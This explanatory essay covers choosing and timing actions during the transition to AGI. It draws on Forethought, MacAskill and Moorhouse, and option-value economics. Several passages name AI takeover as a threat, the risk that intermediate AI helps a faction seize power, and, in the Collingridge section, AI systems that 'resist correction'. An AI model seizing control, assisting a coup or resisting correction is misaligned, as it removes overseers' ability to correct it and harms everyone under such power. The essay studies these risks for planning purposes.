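# How to choose and time actions that shape the transition to AGI

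## What is the AGI transition, and what can still be chosen?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. The AGI transition is the period between today's AI and a world in which AGI or stronger systems do much of the work and research. Nobody knows how long this period will last or how it will end. Some decisions people make during it could be very hard to reverse, so researchers, funders and policymakers want to know which actions would do the most good, and when.

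Definitions of AGI vary enough to mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes eight. Some require AI to match the best human experts, some require it to set and pursue its own goals, and one requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. The report's preferred definition covers economically valuable work in general, rather than intellectual work specifically. In a 2023 survey it cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

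Part of that gap comes from the difference between building a technology and putting it to use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people build it into products and workplaces; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. American factories took two to four decades to show the gains from electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delays may be shorter for AI. The transition includes all three stages, and dangerous capabilities can matter well before the third.

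Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It might arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that superintelligence could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space in quick succession. The danger that gets the most attention is AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control against people's wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on avoiding it.

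Some people don't expect superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams in November 2026, sees no risk that it is coming and thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology. If she is right, there are still choices to make about who controls AI, but superintelligence won't set a deadline for them.

A transition path is one course the transition could take, including who builds the systems, how fast, under what rules and with what result. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sketches several, dated by when AI research is fully automated rather than when AGI arrives. In one, a leading American company reaches that point by the end of 2027, software improvements then drive very fast progress, and most governments have barely begun to use AI. In another, the date is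 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. Progress could also stall for technical reasons, or because credit tightens or the public turns against AI.

A strategy is a proposal for the whole transition, such as prohibiting superintelligence, pacing its development or keeping one country in the lead. An intervention is a particular action by a particular actor, such as a foundation funding a research programme or a legislature passing a law. Each intervention has a lead time, the delay before it takes effect, and a window, the period in which it can still have its intended effect. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office. This is more valuable if full automation is a decade or two away than if it arrives in 2027, because the winners need time to rise from the state legislature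 to more influential posts.

In December 2026 AI is improving fast, and people still direct the work of improving it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and staff use the models mainly as assistants. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes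 a sharper change at OpenAI, where the models' error in predicting unseen material from the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

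### Who can act, and what each actor controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He therefore rejects the comparison with a roll of the dice, where the odds are fixed. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so readers may want to discount his further claim that halting development would be a mistake. But his point about choice does not depend on that claim, and people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence also assume that the outcome can still be changed.

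AI companies decide what to train, when to train it, which safeguards to build in and what outsiders may see. They can slow themselves down without anyone's permission. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how far a system does what its makers intend). Companies' control over information may matter just as much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is respectable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the central finding.

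No company can slow its rivals by its own decision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures on the company's training progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping they would provide a shared basis for pacing. He proposed that developers promise not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their systems better, but such a promise would bind only the companies that make it.

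Governments can bind the other actors by requiring tests, blocking releases and controlling exports, and they can negotiate with other states. Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would use this power very differently. Amodei's outline for legislation includes compulsory risk assessments, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to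 letting firms that compete for customers and investors set the pace. He argues that technology follows money and that regulation changes where the money is.

Public and philanthropic funders decide which work has the money to go ahead. Sarma and colleagues want them to pay for continuous testing of AI capabilities by organizations outside the leading companies. But Forethought argues that if little time remains, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it will be difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

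Researchers supply the methods and evidence that everyone else relies on, and this work is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The public influences the transition by voting, protesting and buying AI products. Marchers in London demonstrated against "AI extinction" in November 2026, and Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced development. Customers' growing demand for frontier models, meanwhile, gives developers a reason to train the next one. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5 times per active business user between April and November.

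### Three questions that people run together

Shaping the AGI transition involves three separate questions: which path is best, which action would move the world towards it, and when someone should take that action. People arguing about AI often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Amodei has called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first is a judgement about what any action could bring about and the second is about which path is best, so a person can accept either without the other. Someone who thinks a worldwide pause is by far the best path, but doubts that any government will agree to one, has reason to work on something else or on whatever makes governments unwilling.

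People can also condemn a path without proposing an alternative. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that the industry would probably have to take "meaningfully different actions" from those on its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of what these were. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China. Even people who share an aim can disagree about timing. Representative Yassamin Ansari says Congress cannot wait until 2027 to act, but someone with the same aim could prefer a law that draws on another year of evidence.

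Forecasts alone do not settle any of this. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who reads a forecast that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

### Two kinds of effect

The usual way to compare actions with uncertain results is by their expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A grant with a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10 lives, twice that of a grant certain to save five.

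Forethought applies this to two things an action might do. It might lower the chance of AI takeover, which Forethought calls takeover impact. Or it might improve the future that follows if people avoid takeover, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI; this is trajectory impact. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding takeover if the actor does nothing, and *v* the value of the future in that case, on a scale where the best future scores 1 and takeover scores 0. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *v*, and the gains are:

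- takeover impact = (increase in *p*) × *v*
- trajectory impact = *p* × (increase in *v*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.5. Raising *p* by 0.05 then adds 0.025 to the expected value of the future, while raising *v* by 0.05 adds 0.04. If *v* is only 0.2, because a handful of people are likely to end up owning nearly everything, the same reduction in takeover risk adds just 0.01, since the future it protects is worth less. If *v* is still 0.5 but *p* is 0.4, the gain from raising *v* drops to 0.02, because takeover would probably prevent the improvement. People who work only on preventing takeover therefore still need a view about coups and wars, as do people working on better institutions about takeover.

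When an action raises both *p* and *v*, as many do, the total gain exceeds the sum of the two products by the increase in *p* times the increase in *v*. Forethought includes this extra gain by weighting the improvement in *v* by the new, higher probability of avoiding takeover. Scoring takeover at zero is a simplification too. If a future under AI control would have some value, preventing takeover gains only the difference between *v* and that value. If that future would be worse than nothing, preventing takeover gains more than *v*.

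Forethought's note gives two estimates of *v*, one from each author, treating it as the chance of a near-best future. Each author multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people comes to control almost all resources, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that these people keep reflecting and manage to bargain with those who want something different. For a world in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, one author's estimate was 0.21 and the other's was 0.044. Most of the gap comes from the probability about values, which one put at 57 percent and the other at 16 percent. On these figures, a given cut in takeover risk is worth almost five times as much to one author as to the other. Both describe many of their inputs as guesses and consider the conceptual point more important than the numbers, which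 seems right when the numbers differ this much.

### A foundation with one budget

In a hypothetical case, a foundation has one budget and wants the transition to go well. It could fund a government office that tests AI systems, with a lead time of one year. It could fund technology that lets countries check each other's compliance with an international AI agreement, with a lead time of four years. It could also split the money between the two, or hold it and decide later.

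The foundation controls only money. The office will achieve little unless companies hand over their systems and the government acts on the results. The verification technology will achieve nothing unless states want an agreement, although they may be more likely to want one if they know they can check compliance. Neither project is a strategy, because each could support several different ones. An office that finds dangerous behaviour is useful under most rules for developing AI, and verification would serve an international ban and an international limit on the speed of development equally well.

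Both projects could lower the chance of takeover. Either might also improve the future if no takeover happens. The office might find systems that would help someone stage a coup, and the agreement might give states more time for other decisions. Even if the foundation's staff all believe that a verified worldwide limit is the best path, they might disagree about the grant because some doubt that states will sign or that four years remain.

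If the window for both projects closes in three years, the office will have been working for two years by then, but the verification technology will be unfinished. If the window stays open for ten years, both will be ready in time, and the choice depends on how much each would change. Holding the money in reserve lets the foundation learn more about how long the window will stay open, but neither project's lead time starts until the foundation spends the money. If it waits two years and then chooses verification, the technology will be ready six years from now.

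## Why might action now count for more than action later?

A foundation considering a four-year project has an obvious reason to start soon if the window may close in five. The general argument behind that reason has five premises:

1. Some choices that people make during the AGI transition will have lasting effects.
2. People will make those choices within a limited period.
3. What people do now can influence the choices.
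4. That influence shrinks with time, or takes so long to build that the work has to begin early.
5. Acting early costs less than it gains.

If all five are true of the same action, someone should take it now. Separate examples of each don't show that everything about AI is urgent. Human extinction has lasting effects, treaty negotiations have long lead times and a small research grant costs little, but the grant is urgent only if it can influence a lasting choice that people will soon make.

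### Lasting effects and a limited period

Extinction is the most obvious lasting effect. Another concern is lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. Even the most determined regimes of the past could change, because rulers died, successors had other ideas and foreign armies invaded. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. A computer can store many copies of a detailed statement of someone's values and correct any errors. AI officials who share those values need not age or retire, and if their institution dominates the world, no rival can overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

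That claim is about what would be technically feasible. It assumes that people can make AI systems pursue the aims they are given, and it leaves open whether anyone would try. The time-sensitivity argument requires only a much weaker claim, because a law or treaty that shapes events for fifty years is worth some effort to get right at the start, even if it isn't permanent.

The claim that the period is limited depends more on how AI develops. If AI speeds up progress as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the big choices will come close together. If progress is slower, the same choices will be spread over several decades, and people will have time to try a rule and replace it if it fails. Some ordinary political deadlines would remain, such as elections and treaty conferences.

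### Why early moves can outweigh later ones

A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how influence can shrink with time. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls swings at first and then settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

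At every stage, the expected final share of red equals the current share, because the possible gain and loss from the next draw balance out. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls out of three, so the expected final share is two thirds. If the first draw is blue, the expected share is one third. The colour of that draw makes a difference of a third to the expected final share. After a hundred draws the urn holds 102 balls, and the colour of the next one makes a difference of 1/103, just under one percentage point. After *n* draws, the difference is 1/(*n* + 3).

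Suppose someone wants to raise the expected share of red from a half to two thirds. Before the first draw, adding one red ball is enough. If they wait a hundred draws and there are then 51 balls of each colour, they need to add 51 red balls.

Whether waiting was a mistake depends on how fast the draws come. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money that buys one ball today will buy 131 in a century. The patient investor can therefore easily afford the 51 balls if there is one draw a year, but if there is one a month, a hundred draws take a little over eight years and the investor can afford only one and a half. In the urn example, acting early is better only when events move faster than resources grow, so the case for acting early depends heavily on whether the AGI transition will be fast.

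Some real institutions and markets have feedback similar to the urn's. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side that is.

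Arthur's main model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, one naturally inclined to each. Buyers arrive in random order, and every purchase makes the chosen technology more attractive to later buyers. Suppose B's fans prefer it by ten points and each purchase adds one point. If chance puts A more than ten purchases ahead, even B's fans buy A, and so does everyone after them. A two-point subsidy for B might keep B in the market when A leads by eleven, but it has no effect when A leads by fifty. The urn has no such threshold, because late draws always have a small effect. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, concludes that an economy can end up on a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change.

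In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that people read too much into such stories. An arbitrary early choice may persist and do no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. A choice may also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. People have made an avoidable error only if a better option was known and feasible, and Liebowitz and Margolis think convincing examples of this are hard to find. They dispute the most famous one, the claim that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard. They argue that people who lose from a bad arrangement have a reason to look for a better one.

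This objection seriously weakens the claim that acting now can influence the transition for the better. Early actions can have large effects even when nobody knows which outcome to favour. Someone who founds an AI agency in 2026 may shape regulation for decades and still shape it badly. But the expectation that those who lose out will correct mistakes fits voluntary markets better than the cases that worry people about AGI. People not yet born cannot bargain, and people living under a government that AI keeps in power may not be able to either.

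Influence also varies from person to person. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use the opportunities that may exist to safeguard the long-run future, however important the period is. A task that is urgent for a legislator or an engineer at an AI company may be one that someone else cannot do.

### How windows close

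MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities will be gone by the time superintelligence can help. For other work, they accept the objection that superintelligence could solve the remaining problems later, if it does what people want. For example, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster.

Some problems will arise before the AI that could solve them exists. A faction in a government or an AI company might use systems of intermediate ability to seize power. A later superintelligence would not help restore the balance, because the faction would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because helping powerful people seize power is easier for AI systems than seizing it alone. This seems plausible, though it assumes that the systems will help. Developers could train them to refuse, but would have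 to do so before a faction tried to use them.

Some actions also have to start early because they take a long time to have an effect. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much where people need time to consult, persuade and trust each other. Leaders are slow to replace too. Whoever wins the American presidential election of November 2028 will normally hold office until January 2033, so a voter or donor who cares about who governs AI in 2032 has to act by November 2028. Forethought lists slow-moving institutions among the things that people can improve only if they start before an intelligence explosion.

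Leaders also become entrenched. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a technology product that gets ahead gains users, and the larger network adds to its advantage. An AI developer could benefit similarly if revenue from customers pays for the computing power to train its next model. So far the market doesn't look closed, since several companies still compete to build the strongest models. Political entrenchment may be the greater danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that nearly all Americans would now agree that no tiny group should control the government, but that as it becomes clearer who might gain such power from AI, those people will work harder to preserve their chance of getting it.

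Machine learning researchers also lose power over the same period. They can now influence companies by choosing where to work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "union of concerned computer scientists" that would refuse to work for developers who cross agreed lines. That threat will give them little influence once AI can do the research. Staff at Anthropic still use its models mainly as assistants, so researchers probably still have much of this bargaining power, but they cannot save it for later.

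Early rules can also become precedents. Governments are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how far countries build up armies of drones. People can sometimes act early to keep a decision open instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that nobody claims the stars before people have had time to think about who should have them.

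The most distinctive reason action now might count for more is that rivals don't yet know who will win, so each has some reason to protect the loser. The likely winner's reason to do so weakens as the outcome becomes clearer. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising each other that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it.

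How much two countries can gain by making a deal instead of racing depends on how much they value each additional share of what is at stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country values a share at the square root of that share, so the first tenth matters much more than the last. An even chance of everything or nothing is then worth 0.5, the same as a guaranteed 25 percent, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Two countries with even chances need only 50 percent between them to be as well off as if they had raced, and they can share the other half as the gain from a deal. If both come to believe that one has a 95 percent chance of winning, the favourite needs about 90 percent and the other needs a quarter of one percent, which leaves less than 10 percent to share, and that falls to zero once the winner is certain.

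The same calculation shows how the bargain can fail early. If American leaders put their own chance of winning at 80 percent and Chinese leaders put theirs at 60, the two sides need shares of 64 and 36 percent, which leaves nothing to gain from a deal. Uncertainty about who will win therefore helps only if leaders admit they are uncertain. The agreement would also have to hold after one side had won, when the loser might have no means of enforcing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a binding agreement is possible "in principle", but nobody has shown how to make one bind a government that controls superintelligence.

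### Two treaties

Two attempts to govern a new technology by treaty show what early negotiation can and cannot do. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous activities and inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto. By the end of the year the negotiations had stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

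The Outer Space Treaty fared better. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before people first landed on the Moon. It forbids states to claim territory in space, including on the Moon, or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it has lasted nearly sixty years effectively unchanged. Writing in 2025, they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, which would make this a rare chance to influence the rules.

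Uncertainty about who would win explains part of the contrast. In 1967 neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each had something to gain from a rule that the winner could not own it. Baruch presented his plan in 1946, three years before a second country had nuclear weapons, but the chance of a bargain between equals had passed in the summer of 1945, once everyone knew that the United States had the bomb.

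There are other explanations, and two cases are too few to show which is right. The signatories of 1967 gave up little, because nobody could mine or settle the Moon, and missiles on the ground already did most of what weapons in orbit could do. The treaty also required no foreign inspectors on anyone's home soil, whereas Baruch's plan required many. States can also reach agreements after the winners are known. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear powers kept their weapons while other countries promised not to acquire any. That bargain was lopsided, which fits the narrower claim that shared ignorance makes *fair* bargains easier.

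An agreement on AI made soon would share some features of both. Nobody has superintelligence, so its benefits are still hypothetical, as the Moon's were. But a limit on training would require countries to open their data centres to some kind of inspection, and leading companies to give up something they already have. Starting early would leave more time to work on those obstacles, though it would not remove them.

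### Is the present unusually influential?

Reformers in every generation have said that the moment to act is now. People can be right that an opportunity will soon pass and still be wrong about what will last. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill quotes him to show how easily people overrate the events in front of them. Li Si does seem to have been right about the opportunity, since Qin unified China in 221 BC. The dynasty fell about fifteen years later, although the idea of a unified empire survived it.

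MacAskill also doubts that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live. He measures the influence of a time by the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount then rather than investing it. If people alive today aren't among the most influential, there is a strong case for saving. At a real return of 5 percent, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold over the same period.

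The claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live looks improbable before considering the evidence. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance falls to about one in a million trillion. MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". Someone who concludes that they live at the centre of history should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. To raise the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a typical randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, that factor is about three.

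The past also gives a reason to leave resources to later generations. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and thought slavery was natural. Most people today would rather this person had passed on their money than spent it on their own idea of the good. If knowledge and morals keep improving, people in 2400 may feel the same about us.

MacAskill also presents evidence that the present is unusually influential. Humanity lives on one planet, where one group can still affect everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at even 2 percent a year for ten thousand years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He regards rapid growth as the best argument that the present is special, because a period that invents many things is more likely to invent the decisive one. But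 this could be equally true of the next few centuries, so he does not think it singles out the people alive now. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many of the longtermists he knew (people who care above all about the very long-run future) were more confident, and would put the probability that this century is the most influential above 30 percent.

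In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) challenges both of MacAskill's arguments. He notes that the claim at issue assumes that humanity survives and spreads through space, whereas people who think the present is critical usually think so because humanity might not survive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last. A million people are one in 7,700 of that number, and a tenth of that is one in 77,000. This possibility alone makes the starting probability of being among the million most influential people at least ten trillion times greater than one in a million trillion.

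The correction is sound, but one in 77,000 is still a small probability. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000, whereas statisticians commonly call a factor of 100 decisive. The extra probability also comes entirely from futures with very few people, where ranking near the top is easier.

Mogensen also finds the argument from the past unclear, because it depends on separating spending from investment. MacAskill counts time spent persuading people to become impartial altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping the values of one's age as a way people in 1600 might have had real influence. Anyone who spends money for the sake of the distant future is investing in the ordinary sense. If people in 1600 could affect the present through schools, churches and laws, their influence may have been greater than MacAskill allows.

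For the AGI transition, the most important part of this debate is the chance each year that extinction or lock-in will prevent later people from using whatever they inherit. MacAskill treats this risk as a reason to discount the future and leaves it out of his measure of influence. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a response to his paper, calls that decision "pretty weird" and the lack of figures for his own probabilities regrettable. A person choosing when to spend cannot leave the risk out, because waiting could mean losing the chance to act. If money grows by 5 percent a year and nothing else changes, a yearly risk of just under 5 percent cancels the whole benefit of waiting.

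The time-sensitivity argument only requires a foundation to compare spending now with spending at later dates it can save its money for, so the present need not be the most influential time in history. MacAskill accepts that this is the practical question, but he doubts that the present would rank first even among the next thousand years. His general arguments cannot settle whether a particular opportunity, such as researchers' power to refuse work, will disappear within a decade. In 2025 he co-wrote the case for preparing now, which is compatible with his earlier view because a few things can be urgent even in an otherwise unremarkable period.

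### What acting early costs

Early action uses money and skilled workers that would otherwise be available later, when people will probably know more. It can also make a mistake hard to undo, because the feedback that preserves a good early rule will also preserve a bad one. Supporters of early action have to show that its benefits outweigh both drawbacks.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that detailed policies for superintelligence do not yet pass this test. Nobody knows much about the systems, the risks they will pose or the governments that will have to deal with them, and he considers most proposals so far inapplicable and easy to misinterpret. He expects the decisive period to come after companies have widely deployed human-level AI but before superintelligence arrives. He thinks politicians will then consider drastic measures, some wise and some disastrous,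 while job losses and international tension make it harder to choose well.

Leicht criticizes acting early on one kind of project, but he supports early work to prepare the people and institutions that will make those decisions. He recommends work on AI's effects on employment, wider international access to advanced systems, and helping governments understand the technology. He also favors entering the debate about jobs before the parties take sides, because the first sensible proposals can prevent worse ones.

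There are two objections to his timing. He excludes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which the interval between AGI and superintelligence might be too short for any legislature to act. And American politicians have not waited for AGI, since a bill to prohibit superintelligence is already before Congress. The bill may not become law, but if legislators are going to vote on such measures anyway, someone has to work out what they should contain. His distinction is still useful for estimating the downsides of an action. An official who has learned how AI systems work will be useful under almost any policy, whereas a rule that limits training by the amount of computing power may be obsolete as soon as developers find a method that needs less.

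## When is it better to wait?

Waiting makes sense when people expect to learn something that could change their decision and will still be able to act on it. For example, a government that waits a year before limiting some kind of AI training may learn that the limit is unnecessary, or that it should cover something else. Economists use the term "option value" for what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

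Two papers from 1974 established the idea for irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value to people in its wild state is uncertain. A planner who only compares the expected benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because the planner can still flood a preserved valley next year but can't restore a flooded one. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages, a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis, leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often.

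An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A government can adopt a permanent measure against a danger that has an even chance of being real. The measure is worth +100 if the danger is real and -60 if it isn't, so adopting it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 60 = 20. If the government waits a year and learns the truth, it will adopt the measure only if the danger is real. But there is a chance, *q*, that it will no longer be able to adopt the measure by then. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 100 × (1 - *q*), or 50(1 - *q*). If *q* is 0, waiting is worth 50, and the option value is the extra 30. Waiting is better as long as *q* is below 0.6.

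Now suppose the government can undo the measure after a year, at a total loss of 10. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 10 = 45, and waiting is better only if *q* is below 0.1.

Both versions assume that a year will settle whether the danger is real. If the evidence at the end of the year is right only 75 percent of the time, waiting to decide on the permanent measure is worth 30(1 - *q*) and is the better choice only if *q* is below a third. If the evidence is right just 60 percent of the time, waiting gains nothing, because the government would adopt the measure whatever the evidence showed. Even after a reassuring result, there would still be a 40 percent chance that the danger was real, and the measure would be worth 0.4 × 100 - 0.6 × 60 = 4.

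The government could also prepare while it waits. If *q* is 0.8, waiting is worth only 10. But suppose the government could cut *q* to 0.2 by spending 5 on drafting the law and training inspectors. Waiting would then be worth 40 - 5 = 35, which is better than acting at once or waiting without preparing.

Applying this to AI requires deciding which choice is irreversible. People who want to prohibit superintelligence see building it as the irreversible choice, like flooding the valley, because a later government could lift a ban but might be unable to undo a takeover. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) claims in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would be hard to reverse too, because AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to restart. This is a real drawback of pausing, but investors have returned after earlier slumps in AI funding,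 and people may have no second chance after a takeover.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting can make change harder even if the opportunity to act doesn't end suddenly. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

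Leaded petrol is an example. Researchers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, but scientists took decades to gather good evidence about how small doses affected everyone else. By then carmakers had designed their engines for leaded fuel. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

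In the government's case, suppose that the window is certain to stay open but a year of growing dependence on the technology cuts the permanent measure's benefit from 100 to 70. Waiting is then worth 35, still more than the 20 from acting now. If the benefit falls below 40, waiting is worth less than acting now.

Collingridge recommended technologies and policies whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct with little loss. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The numbers above support his advice, since being able to undo the measure at a loss of 10 raised the value of acting now from 20 to 45. A licensing rule that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it has some of this advantage. The advice is harder to apply to AI systems themselves if companies and governments come to rely on them quickly, or if the systems resist correction.

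### Which questions can wait for better researchers?

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on threats to humanity's survival does the most good. One reason to work later is that people see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends a year on a particular risk long before it arrives may prepare for the wrong version of it.

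Four other considerations favour starting early. It is easier to set the course of a field while it is small. Skills that people learn early help with all their later work, and people who join early can recruit others. Some work also has what Ord called serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He concluded that the decade to 2024 should include more work on setting direction, improving skills and growing the field, and that more of the research on specific risks should come after that.

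AI strengthens the case for doing some work later, because enormous numbers of capable AI researchers may be available to help by then. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 post by researchers at Forethought, works out the consequences. Punting on a question means leaving it for better-informed people or more capable AI to answer.

Their argument is about AI strategy, the study of how the transition might go and what people should do about it. The field has more open questions than researchers can answer now. At some point AI will give people far more capacity for this work, so an extra month of human research before then may turn out to be worth a hundredth as much as it seemed, or less. The exceptions are research that informs decisions people must make before that point, and research that makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

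The post calls the time until then the early period. It ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, so that the new capacity has some time to produce results. The researchers roughly guess that this will take five years, but it could take anywhere from one and a half to fifteen. Unless AI improves extremely abruptly, they expect the early period to end before superintelligence arrives.

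Researchers would keep working on questions about the early period itself, such as how the AI industry will develop and whether AI systems that seek power could be dangerous before superintelligence. They would also study whether some checks and balances depend on the government needing human staff who can refuse an order. If so, people will have to find that out and fix it before AI replaces the staff. Researchers should also ask which early decisions will be hard to reverse and which kinds of work people should automate first.

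More surprisingly, the list includes basic conceptual questions, such as which AI systems count as single entities and how beings of vastly different abilities could live together. AI may be able to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, human work on concepts would stay useful for longer than most other human work. Some of these questions may also need years of thinking in sequence (Ord's "serial depth").

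For issues that arise later, the researchers would start by assuming that a question can wait, and would work on it only if they found a specific reason not to. They apply this to several areas:

| Area | Can probably wait | May be worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead to better rules later |
| Alignment | Aligning systems as their intelligence approaches its limits | Making earlier systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
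| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Guarding against nearer-term coups, and building coalitions against later ones |
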